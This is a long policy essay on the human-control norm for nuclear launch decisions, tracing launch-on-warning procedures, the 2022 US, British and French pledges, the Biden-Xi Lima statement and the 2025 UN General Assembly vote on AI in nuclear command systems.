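# Will Humans Keep Control of Nuclear Launch Decisions? The Durability of a Norm Under Pressure from AI

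## What does human control of a nuclear launch decision mean?

Nuclear command and control is the system by which a state decides whether to use its nuclear weapons and carries out that decision. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Since 2022 most of them have declared, in varying words, that a human must make any decision to use these weapons. That standard is the human-control norm. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found no clear official position on human control in Russia, India, Israel or North Korea.

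The declarations came as armed forces began to explore artificial intelligence (AI) for the systems around the weapons. These systems, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), comprise the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a launch. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, knows of no serious proposal to entrust a computer with the launch decision itself. The contested uses include merging data from sensors and drawing up options for commanders. A state could therefore technically comply with the norm while machines did much of the work leading up to the decision. How much that matters depends on what the person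 at the end of the process does and how much time that person has.

### A launch under warning

Outsiders know the American procedure best. Its hardest case is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. American officials tend to call this "launch under attack", a term that Su and colleagues consider misleading here because the missiles would leave before any enemy warhead had gone off. Waiting is risky because a first strike could destroy the missiles in their silos and the command system. A missile fired from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast might take 15. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) and the Congressional Research Service both give these figures. The steps described next must all fit within those times.

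Satellites with infrared sensors watch for missile launches worldwide and provide the first reports, while ground radars detect and track the missiles in flight. Another system combines the two streams of data, following a principle the military calls dual phenomenology. Under this principle, an assessment should draw on two independent sources that work by different physical principles, because a fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time. Crews at two Air Force bases have three minutes from the first reports to judge provisionally whether North America is under attack. According to Blair, at least one launch needs assessing every day.

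If the event looks like an attack, an emergency conference links the president with the defense secretary and the country's most senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, explains the options. In some high-threat situations, this briefing may last only 30 seconds. A military aide carries the same options on paper in a satchel called the "football". Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the decade before he wrote, the main advisers often weren't reached in time. Sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone on the line with the head of Strategic Command.

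The president may then have six minutes or less to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at under ten. He can pick a prepared plan or ask for a new one, but a new plan could take hours or days and is hardly an option with missiles in the air. He can also decline to fire. He doesn't need anyone's agreement, which is what "sole presidential authority" means. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) traces this authority to several statutes and the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers are only required to obey legal orders, but the Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality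 would more likely lead to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, than to outright refusal.

Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon's war room, which has been listening in, asks him to confirm his identity with a code from the "biscuit", a card he carries. That takes seconds. The war room then needs a couple of minutes to format and send the order. The order, which is shorter than a tweet, specifies the war plan and the starting time, and includes a code to unlock the weapons and another that must match one in the crews' safes. It normally goes straight to the crews. Minuteman crews can finish their checklist in little more than a minute, and as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president gives the order. A submarine needs about 15 minutes and a bomber about eight hours. Strategic Command could try to send a cancellation, but Blair thinks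 it would almost certainly arrive too late.

His figures add up to fourteen and a half minutes: three to assess, half a minute to brief, six to decide and five to launch. That doesn't include the time it takes to find the president and get people on the line. There is some slack if the missile comes from Russian soil, but practically none if it comes from a submarine offshore. The time for deciding is whatever is left of the flight time after the technical and procedural steps. Between neighbours, there can be almost none. Su and colleagues recount that after India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

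People disagree about whether a president with six minutes to decide controls a nuclear launch. Blair, who co-founded the disarmament movement Global Zero, thought the procedure could in practice determine the president's choice. He described the response to an apparent attack as scripted, with everyone on the call expecting the president to approve a launch, and he wanted the United States to give up launch on warning and the silo missiles that encourage it. Others, whose case the Congressional Research Service sets out, see nothing inherently dangerous in having the option to launch on warning. They argue that a president can wait for better information, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack. Missiles on submarines might well survive a first strike, so waiting need not mean losing the power to retaliate. A president can therefore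 wait, both legally and technically, but it is harder to say whether he would under that pressure, because even the worst false alarms of the Cold War ended, by Blair's account, before anyone notified the president.

Other nuclear-armed states vary in who can order a strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Senate Committee Hearing on Presidential Nuclear Strike Authority* (2017) lists France and North Korea with the United States as states where one leader can order a strike alone. In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorize a strike, and an executive council advises it. Pakistan's council must reach consensus, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which also cites experts who doubt that any single person controls Israel's weapons. In China, the authority may lie with the Central Military Commission or with its chairman alone. The evidence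 is a military text from 2004, and later reforms may have changed who holds the authority.

Human control of a launch decision does not depend on which human holds the authority. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance permission to use nuclear weapons, a practice their successors rolled back at the end of the Cold War. The advance permission weakened civilian control but did not violate the human-control norm, because a general can satisfy that norm as well as a president can.

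### Informing, making and executing the decision

In the United States, sensors, warning crews and briefers inform the decision to launch, the president makes it, and the war room and launch crews carry it out. A government that promises human control may mean control of any or all of these three stages.

Most attention goes to who makes the launch decision, but a promise about that leaves open who, or what, informs it. Lin imagines a process that runs without people from raw satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation for the national leader, who then says yes or no. Technically there is a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person takes a positive step. But the leader knows nothing about the attack except what the machine has reported, and people already tend to defer to computers, a tendency known as automation bias.

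Lin illustrates what such a chain would lack with a false alarm in November 1979, caused by a training tape in an operational American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains, by design, all the sensor data of a real attack, so an AI merging that data would almost certainly have reported one. To recognize the error, someone had to check information outside the data. Using two kinds of sensor does not protect against a fault that enters the system downstream of both.

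People have long done this sort of checking. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) notes that the human in the loop has historically verified and analysed what the warning systems report and dealt with technical faults, as well as making the launch decision. The American formula of 2022 is broad enough to cover that work, since it keeps a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. But Su and colleagues observe that no state has yet fully explained which actions count as "critical". A government could decide that neither the three-minute assessment nor the software that ranks the president's options is critical, and still claim, without lying, to have kept its word. The Arms Control Association's proposed firebreak would close part of this gap by keeping the early-warning systems separate from those that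 authorise a launch and requiring a person to carry the output of one to the other.

Execution gets less attention. A state could leave the decision with its leader and automate everything after it. A good reason to automate some of these steps is that a genuine order might still get through after an attack has damaged communications. This would perhaps remove less human judgement than one might suppose. By Blair's description, the crews compare codes and, if the codes match, assume that the order came from the president. Their job doesn't include judging whether the war is wise. Full automation would still remove their check on the order's authenticity and the slight possibility that someone refuses to carry it out.

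Su and colleagues also found that governments use "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human control" without agreed definitions. "Human on the loop" usually means that a person watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it. That could be a reasonable safeguard for a battlefield weapon when there are minutes to spare, but for a launch order that takes effect in under five minutes, it would be much weaker than requiring a person to act before anything happens.

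### Automation before and after machine learning

Human control of a launch decision has to allow for some use of computers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that many states have already automated parts of their early warning, command and control, and missile targeting, in some cases with a decades-old type of AI that follows fixed rules. Human experts write if-then instructions, such as "if a satellite and a radar both report a missile on course for North America, raise the alarm", and the machine applies them. Airliner autopilots work the same way. Such systems are reliable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in situations the experts didn't foresee.

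In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples instead of writing its rules, and the program adjusts a vast set of internal numbers, called parameters, to capture the patterns in those examples. Lin rightly insists that this is still only a way of programming a computer, so AI could in principle be used anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that computers already are. But an engineer who inspects an advanced learned system finds only parameters, without the readable rules that make it possible, at least in principle, to trace how a fixed-rule program gets from input to output.

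Because the world has had few nuclear crises, developers would also have to train a warning system largely on simulated ones. The Arms Control Association worries that an algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks would learn the quirks of the simulation and mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues considered machine learning too immature for nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it late. AI has improved a great deal since then, and official attitudes have changed too. The Congressional Research Service reports that General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

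Whether a program uses machine learning matters little at the moment of decision, because no president can audit either kind in six minutes. It matters in the years before, when engineers test the system and officers learn when to distrust it. If that work is part of informing the decision, human control has to include it, and machine learning makes that work harder to do well.

### The norm and its grounds

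A norm is a standard of proper conduct that states expect one another to follow, whether or not it is law. If nine governments each kept people in charge of launches for their own reasons, and none cared what the others did, they would have a common practice but no norm. Su and colleagues call human control an "implicit norm" among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), which have broadly accepted it without a formal joint declaration. That description is slightly at odds with their own finding that Russia has taken no clear official stance.

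States may hold to the same norm for different reasons. Some reasons are prudential, meaning that they depend on consequences. Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, gave a prudential reason in December 2024, when he called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons because specialists had not yet fully studied the AI technologies. The word "currently" matters because someone who kept the norm only for this reason would no longer have a reason to keep it once the technologies had been studied and had performed well.

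A principled reason for human control would hold even if breaking the rule gave better results in some cases. For example, someone might believe that a decision to kill millions of people must be made by a person who can answer for it, which a machine cannot do. Evidence that the machine makes fewer mistakes would not count against this belief.

It isn't always obvious which kind of reason someone is giving. Lin wants humans to decide because wisdom, compassion and mercy have a part in such decisions, and because people without a genuine fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make them. This sounds like a reason of principle, but he leaves open whether computers might show the same traits in the long term. If they did, his argument as it stands would give no reason to prefer a human.

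### How one would know that the norm is durable

A durable norm would have to govern what states say, what they build, and what they would do in a crisis. A state might follow the norm in two of these and break it in the third. It might repeat its pledge of human control every year while installing software that leaves its leader nothing to decide. Or it might build its systems carefully but, with missiles reported in the air, accept the machine's recommendation because nobody had time to question it.

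Outsiders can follow what governments say in public and some of what they build, but they cannot see the software. Anyone can read that the American programme to sustain and modernise NC3 will cost an estimated $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, and can learn the names of the new satellites and aircraft. Lin contrasts software with what older arms control dealt with, such as missile silos and submarines under construction, which a satellite could photograph. Satellite images cannot show what a program does. Inspectors on site would fare little better, because they would need to view the code that is actually running, and a determined state could disguise what the code was for. Lin adds that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. A state that had kept people in charge would therefore struggle to prove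 it.

Little is publicly known about even the human side of these arrangements. When Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared launch authority in the nine nuclear-armed states, their publisher could identify almost no other work on the subject since a 1975 report to Congress, apart from one short 2017 study. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making Individual Versus Group Process* takes nearly all its main examples from the United States, partly because of secrecy.

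Nobody can observe in advance how a government will act in a crisis, and the government itself may not know. Exercises and the recollections of retired commanders offer some evidence, and the evidence on launch on warning is discouraging. American policy in the Cold War assumed that the country could absorb a first wave of attacks and then retaliate. General Lee Butler, who had commanded the strategic forces, later recalled that nobody at the operational level ever accepted this, and that the planners built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. President Obama directed the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning, but Blair reported in 2018 that exercises still put the president under the same pressure. No official had renounced the stated policy, yet anyone who relied on it would have misjudged how the United States was preparing to fight.

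## How did the norm form?

People made nuclear launch decisions for decades before any government promised to keep it that way. According to Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, the United States was the first of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to make this official policy, in 2022. By the end of 2024, Britain and France had made the same promise, and the presidents of the United States and China had jointly affirmed a shorter version of it. Governments had turned the practice into a stated rule in about three years, with very little argument.

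### How norms usually spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) is a widely cited account of how such rules arise. It describes a life cycle of three stages: a norm emerges, then spreads quickly, and finally becomes so familiar that people stop noticing it.

The first stage depends on "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper conduct who set out to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, which meant persuading commanders to stop treating captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and they nearly always face older norms and interests that conflict with the new one.

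If a norm's advocates persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink think this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted it. Some states are also "critical", meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. In the campaign against land mines, these were the countries that made or used the mines. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty in December, although the United States stayed out.

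Past the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home. States that already follow it praise those who join and criticise those who don't, and the latecomers want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, and then about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted, and few now discuss whether women should vote. Many norms never get that far, and Finnemore and Sikkink do not claim that the sequence is inevitable.

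They also suggest telling a norm from a habit by whether people who depart from it feel obliged to explain themselves. When the United States kept using land mines in South Korea, it gave reasons, which it wouldn't have needed to do if nobody thought the mines were wrong.

### From a commission's advice to a line in the Pentagon's review

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report. Its chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* advised the government to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commissioners wanted the declaration included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out each administration's nuclear policy, and wanted Washington to press Russia and China for the same commitment. They presented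 the requirement for human authorisation as existing policy, citing a Pentagon handbook that required the president's explicit authorisation. They accepted the use of AI in early warning and in combining data from several sensors, where it might filter out false detections.

The commissioners argued that a public pledge would calm rivals who feared a surprise attack launched by a machine. They called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating even when it is certain that the other won't. Their description better fits an assurance game, because states would have less reason to build risky launch systems once they were confident that nobody else was building them. In an assurance game, a promise can hold without any threat of punishment as long as the players believe it, but the commissioners conceded that nobody could verify this pledge.

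Chris McGuire, an arms control specialist then at the White House, proposed much the same thing in mid-2021. He and Vaddi later recalled the episode in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. McGuire remembers that Defense Department officials found the idea "weird" and wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision. In his telling, the line got into the review almost because the department had "bigger fish to fry". Vaddi recalls a similar mood among nuclear specialists, who were worried about late and costly modernisation programmes and what China and Russia wanted, and couldn't see what AI changed. But he gives the drafters somewhat more credit than McGuire does, saying that they and the leaders who approved the review wanted it to include some language on AI.

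Both men are recalling events from some years ago, and McGuire is describing the success of his own idea, but their accounts are consistent. The Pentagon allowed the sentence because it had no plans that the sentence would obstruct.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop, "in all cases", for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The commitment comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised use, after more familiar reassurances, for example that American missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that the forces could absorb a first attack. The paragraph does not mention AI.

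### Allies first, then everyone

The Pentagon published its review on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). Three months earlier, the American, British and French governments had issued a joint paper with nearly the same wording. Vaddi nevertheless describes Britain and France as following the American lead. The likely explanation is that the review existed in classified form well before its release. In *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals*, Kimball (2022) complained that the Pentagon had held back the public version for nearly seven months.

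France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted their joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York that August. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, assigns it to the First Committee, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, but the paper's heading shows that it was for the review conference. Human control is the seventh of nine items in its list of ways to reduce risk. The three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for the actions critical to informing and executing their "sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. They described this as "consistent with long-standing policy" and, again, did not mention AI.

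The three governments offered the list as material that the conference might endorse, but the conference ended without an agreed outcome. The paper's framing may have made wider support harder to get. By calling these practices "responsible", the governments tied human control to an idea of what a nuclear power should be, the kind of appeal to identity that Finnemore and Sikkink would expect to work. But they also condemned Russia's "irresponsible and dangerous" rhetoric over Ukraine in the opening paragraph, so Russia would have had to accept the standard from governments that were presenting Russia as the bad example.

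The State Department next tried to extend the promise to all countries. On 16 February 2023, at a conference in The Hague on military AI, it launched a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Unlike the earlier documents that contained the promise, this one was about AI. Its nuclear clause, quoted at the time in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, repeated the joint paper's wording almost exactly but applied it to "States" in general. A writer for Lawfare observed that the phrase had quickly become American "stock language".

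The final version of the declaration dropped the nuclear clause. On 1 November Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed this version, as the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) records, and the number soon reached 47, according to Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, compared the versions and found no reference to nuclear weapons in the final one, but he gives no reason for the deletion.

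The State Department does not appear to have explained in public why it removed the clause, either. A commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, urged the government to "push for consensus on the nuclear norms" that it had taken out. That advice would make sense if other governments had objected to the clause, or if American diplomats had dropped a sensitive subject to collect signatures faster, so the reason remains a guess. The change attracted so little notice that the Arms Control Association's November 2024 brief still described the declaration as recommending a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

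### The approach to China

With the clause gone from the declaration, American officials appealed directly to China and Russia. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control and that Washington would welcome "a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". As The Japan Times (2024) reported his appeal, the commitment was that only humans, and never AI, would make decisions on using nuclear weapons. That was a reasonable interpretation of the 2022 texts, but they covered more than the decision and didn't name AI.

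The follow-up to the Hague conference was held in Seoul in September. Nearly 100 countries took part, and nearly 60 endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" that included a call to keep humans involved in all nuclear-related decisions, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. China attended but declined to endorse the blueprint.

Two months later, President Xi agreed to a shorter statement when he met Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The two affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and spoke of developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Vaddi says the Americans had worked towards this for a couple of years, and McGuire points out that the Chinese government rarely says anything about nuclear policy.

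The diplomats got the same sentence into both governments' readouts, the summaries each side publishes after such a meeting. People often call this an agreement, as Shanahan does, but Vaddi, who had worked on these issues inside the administration, says "I wouldn't call it an agreement". He considers the matching sentence a win by the standards of arms control between the two countries, and a sign that they share an intention. His description seems better, because neither side signed anything and the sentence contains no definitions and no procedure for asking whether the other side is keeping to it.

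### How the promise shrank

The documents differ in what they reserve for humans and in whether they connect it with AI.

| Date | Who | What humans must control | AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | NSCAI | Authorising nuclear use | Yes |
| July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use | No |
| October 2022 | U.S. Department of Defense | The same, for decisions to start and to stop | No |
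| February 2023 | State Department, draft declaration | The same as July 2022, for all states | Yes |
| November 2023 | State Department, final declaration | No nuclear clause | Yes |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint, as reported by Computing | All nuclear-related decisions | Yes |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | In the next sentence |

The American review of 2022 assumes that the president makes the decision, and promises to keep people involved in informing it and carrying it out. In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed only that humans should control the decision itself. A government could therefore hand the analysis of warning data and the transmission of launch orders entirely to machines and still honour their statement. They also left out the explicit commitment to keep people involved in stopping a nuclear war, which only the American review contained.

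The United States still stood by its own wider promise. In October 2024, a few weeks before Lima, the administration repeated the 2022 sentence in a policy framework on AI in national security. But by the end of 2024, Beijing had endorsed only human control of the decision itself.

How much this matters depends on what one thinks the norm is for. McGuire believes AI has to be "throughout our NC3 complex" because it will greatly improve warning and detection, and he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. The important thing for him is that the president presses the button. That is close to what the commission had asked for, so from his point of view the Lima sentence lost little. Shanahan worries most about AI that gives leaders false confidence in what they think they know. That concern falls under "informing", which the Lima sentence does not address.

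One advantage of the shorter wording is its clarity. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that clear, specific norms work better than complicated ones. Two governments could argue for years about which actions are "critical" to informing a decision, but a launch that no person had decided on would plainly violate the norm. This advantage is limited, though, because governments have no agreed definition of "human control" either.

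### Does the life cycle fit?

The norm's early history partly fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account. Schmidt's commissioners and McGuire acted as norm entrepreneurs, with an official commission and the White House as their platforms. But Finnemore and Sikkink hold that a new norm always has to compete with existing norms and interests, as Dunant's did, and there was no such contest here. McGuire, who was asking the Pentagon to write down what it already did, met with bafflement and then indifference.

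It is hard to say whether the norm reached a tipping point. Just under a third of the UN's 193 members endorsed it in Seoul, but most countries have no nuclear weapons, so their support requires nothing of them. Of the nine that do, three had made the promise by the end of 2022, which is exactly a third. The others did not rush to follow. China made a partial commitment in 2024, and four of the nine still had no clear official position when Su and colleagues looked in 2025. A threshold worked out from campaigns involving dozens of countries may not apply to a group of nine.

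The idea of a critical state, one whose absence would defeat a norm's purpose, is more useful here. Every nuclear-armed state is critical to human control of nuclear weapons, because a single automated arsenal could start a war that destroyed countries whose own leaders had kept control of theirs. A norm that covers only four or five of these states has not achieved its purpose. The ban on land mines, by contrast, could do most of its good without the United States, because each country that gave up mines spared the people who would have stepped on them.

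Dean's appeal in May 2024 looks like the second stage of the cycle, in which states that follow a norm urge others to adopt it. China's response fits less well. If governments adopt norms to belong, we would expect China to have agreed in Seoul, where many others endorsed the text. Instead, it refused there and later accepted a sentence in a meeting with its main rival. Perhaps Xi valued a promise that bound the United States equally, or the status of making it as one of two great powers. He may also have found the narrower wording easier to accept. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

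The third stage is odder because the norm seemed to be taken for granted before anyone had stated it. The Pentagon's reaction in 2021 could have come from people who had absorbed the norm so completely that breaking it seemed absurd, or from people who had never had a use for an automated launch. Either group would ask why anyone would automate one. Finnemore and Sikkink's test is to look for the excuses of those who break a norm, so it cannot separate these explanations until some government breaks the norm or comes close. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet system for retaliation, which predates all of these promises.

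### A norm that nobody yet wanted to break

The early written promise was useful because in 2022 no office in the Pentagon had an automated launch programme to defend, so nobody lobbied against it. Afterwards, McGuire says, a risk that few policymakers had taken seriously became, within about five years, one that everyone thinks about daily. By then the wording was already in place, so an administration that wanted to automate launches would have to disown a published commitment or explain it away, and critics could quote its predecessors against it. Finnemore and Sikkink regard such embarrassment, when advocates point out the gap between a government's words and its actions, as one of the main ways norms take hold. An early promise might also help with the assurance game that the commissioners described, since states find it easier to trust one another's restraint before anyone has started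 building.

However, a promise that requires no sacrifice shows little about the people who make it. The commanders who accepted Dunant's rule gave up doctors and supplies that they could have used, so their compliance showed that the rule could outweigh a military advantage. The Pentagon gave up nothing in 2022, so its promise doesn't show whether it would accept a similar sacrifice. Finnemore and Sikkink also report an argument from earlier research that norms are more likely to be effective if they have survived numerous challenges. By the end of 2024, the norm of human control over nuclear launch decisions had faced hardly any.

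The lack of opposition probably also weakened the text. If the Pentagon had been planning to automate part of the warning system, its lawyers would have wanted to know whether that part was "critical", and the drafters would have had to answer. Nobody had a reason to insist on a definition, so the drafters left the word undefined. International bodies can clarify a norm later by settling what counts as a violation and how other states should respond. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, most norms need such institutions to spread, although women's suffrage spread without them. The norm of human control had none by the end of 2024. Shanahan describes the consensus as one "in principle rather than in practice".

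Washington seemed to give up nothing by making the promise, but the wider wording may have made it harder for other countries to accept. The American declaration included that wording in February 2023 but not in November, whatever the reason, and China would not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which also contained a broad call. China may have objected to something else in the blueprint, which dealt with much more than nuclear weapons. But the only version China accepted was the narrowest. This suggests that the part of the norm about who decides had stronger support from the start than the parts about informing and executing the decision.

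The commissioners noted in a footnote that a country's leaders might break the norm and give launch authority to a machine because they trusted it more than their own people to carry out the order. They doubted that a political agreement could do much about such leaders beyond exposing them as irresponsible. But these leaders could still make the decision themselves and automate only its execution, which the sentence from Lima allows, although the American promise of 2022 rules it out.

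## Has the norm survived the political changes of 2025 and 2026?

The officials who wrote the American pledge of human control left office with President Biden in January 2025. President Trump wanted the United States to win a "race" for global dominance in AI, and Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects that ambition with his government's votes against UN texts on military AI. The pledge had not required the Pentagon to give anything up, and the new administration could have dropped it with little difficulty. But it kept the pledge, repeating it at the United Nations in October 2025 and in its national report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of 2026.

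In between, on 1 December 2025, the same administration voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control of nuclear command systems. Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although several had already promised much the same thing in their own words.

### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico proposed the resolution and began consulting other governments about it in July 2025. Klare describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3. Introducing the draft on 30 October, Mexico's delegate assured the First Committee that it would have no budgetary consequences and create no mechanism or new process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Mexico had also softened the text. Egypt, which voted for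 it, complained in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had declined to support it anyway.

The final text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its opening paragraphs show that members feared AI could reduce human control, distort the conditions in which leaders decide and shorten the time they have, especially close to a launch. Members also feared malfunctions, intrusions, biased training data and "hallucinations" (false outputs presented as fact). Any of these could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

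The Assembly then took note of existing promises, quoting the sentence Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima, and urged other states to make similar declarations. It attributed the wider 2022 promise, on informing and executing a decision, only to France and Britain, although the United States had made it jointly with them. The drafters may have been unsure whether the new administration still stood by that promise, or they may have thought one mention of the United States was enough.

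The main demand is that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for them, whether or not those systems use AI. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control of any such system that uses AI, and stating that the system will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It invited these states to tell other governments how they put this into practice, as far as national security allows. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and placed the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

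Despite the word "demands", an Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation and creates no legal duty. It is also unclear which states the Assembly was addressing. The demand names none, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves the term "nuclear-weapon States" for the five powers it recognises. Read strictly, the request to publish policies might not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

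The Assembly's demand is broader than anything the nuclear powers had promised. It covers whole NC3 systems, while the American, British and French promise covers only "critical" actions. It may be weaker in another respect, because "oversight" could mean only that a human is "on the loop". The phrase about initiating decisions is also hard to apply, since a warning computer that raises an alarm arguably initiates a decision without making one, and no government wants to give up such alarms.

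### Who voted how

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates this vote to 6 November, but the American, British and French governments explained their votes on 31 October. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

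India told the committee that it had abstained. The evidence for China and Pakistan is less direct. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. If that is correct, China and Pakistan must have abstained, because they are not among the nine opponents. Six nuclear-armed states therefore voted against and three abstained.

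A vote against a First Committee text is less dramatic than it may look to outsiders. The committee put 49 of its 63 drafts to a recorded vote that autumn. In the speech that dealt with Mexico's resolution, the American, British and French governments also explained why they could not support five other nuclear texts.

Mexico's resolution won 118 votes, almost the same as the 119 that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records for a resolution in the same session supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. Every nuclear power rejects the ban treaty resolution, and 45 states voted against it, but only nine voted against Mexico's. The difference suggests that many states that usually side with the nuclear powers were unwilling to oppose human control and abstained instead. Japan, for example,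 voted against the ban treaty resolution and abstained on Mexico's.

### Why governments voted against their own policy

Delegations may explain their votes in short speeches. The American, British and French governments explained theirs jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). The other comments below come from the two committee meetings.

| State | Vote | Main comments on the text |
|---|---|---|
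| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | Too little on the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Premature; no shared definition of AI or human control; a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states |
| India | Abstained | No common understanding of the concepts; AI could improve NC3; nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
| Japan | Abstained | Risks and opportunities need a better balance |
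| Australia | For | Too little on the opportunities |
| Switzerland | For | Too vague on human control in the nuclear field; too little on how AI might reduce the risk of war |
| Egypt | For | Too weak, because the risks are real and not merely "possible" |

Australia, Japan and the three Western nuclear powers made almost the same complaint about a lack of balance, but voted three different ways. The complaint has some merit. The only benefit of AI that the Assembly described in any detail was its possible use in verifying disarmament. It did not mention earlier warning or more reliable communications, which American officials hope to gain from AI in NC3. But the lack of balance did not stop Australia from voting yes, and it seems a weak reason to vote against a principle that one shares.

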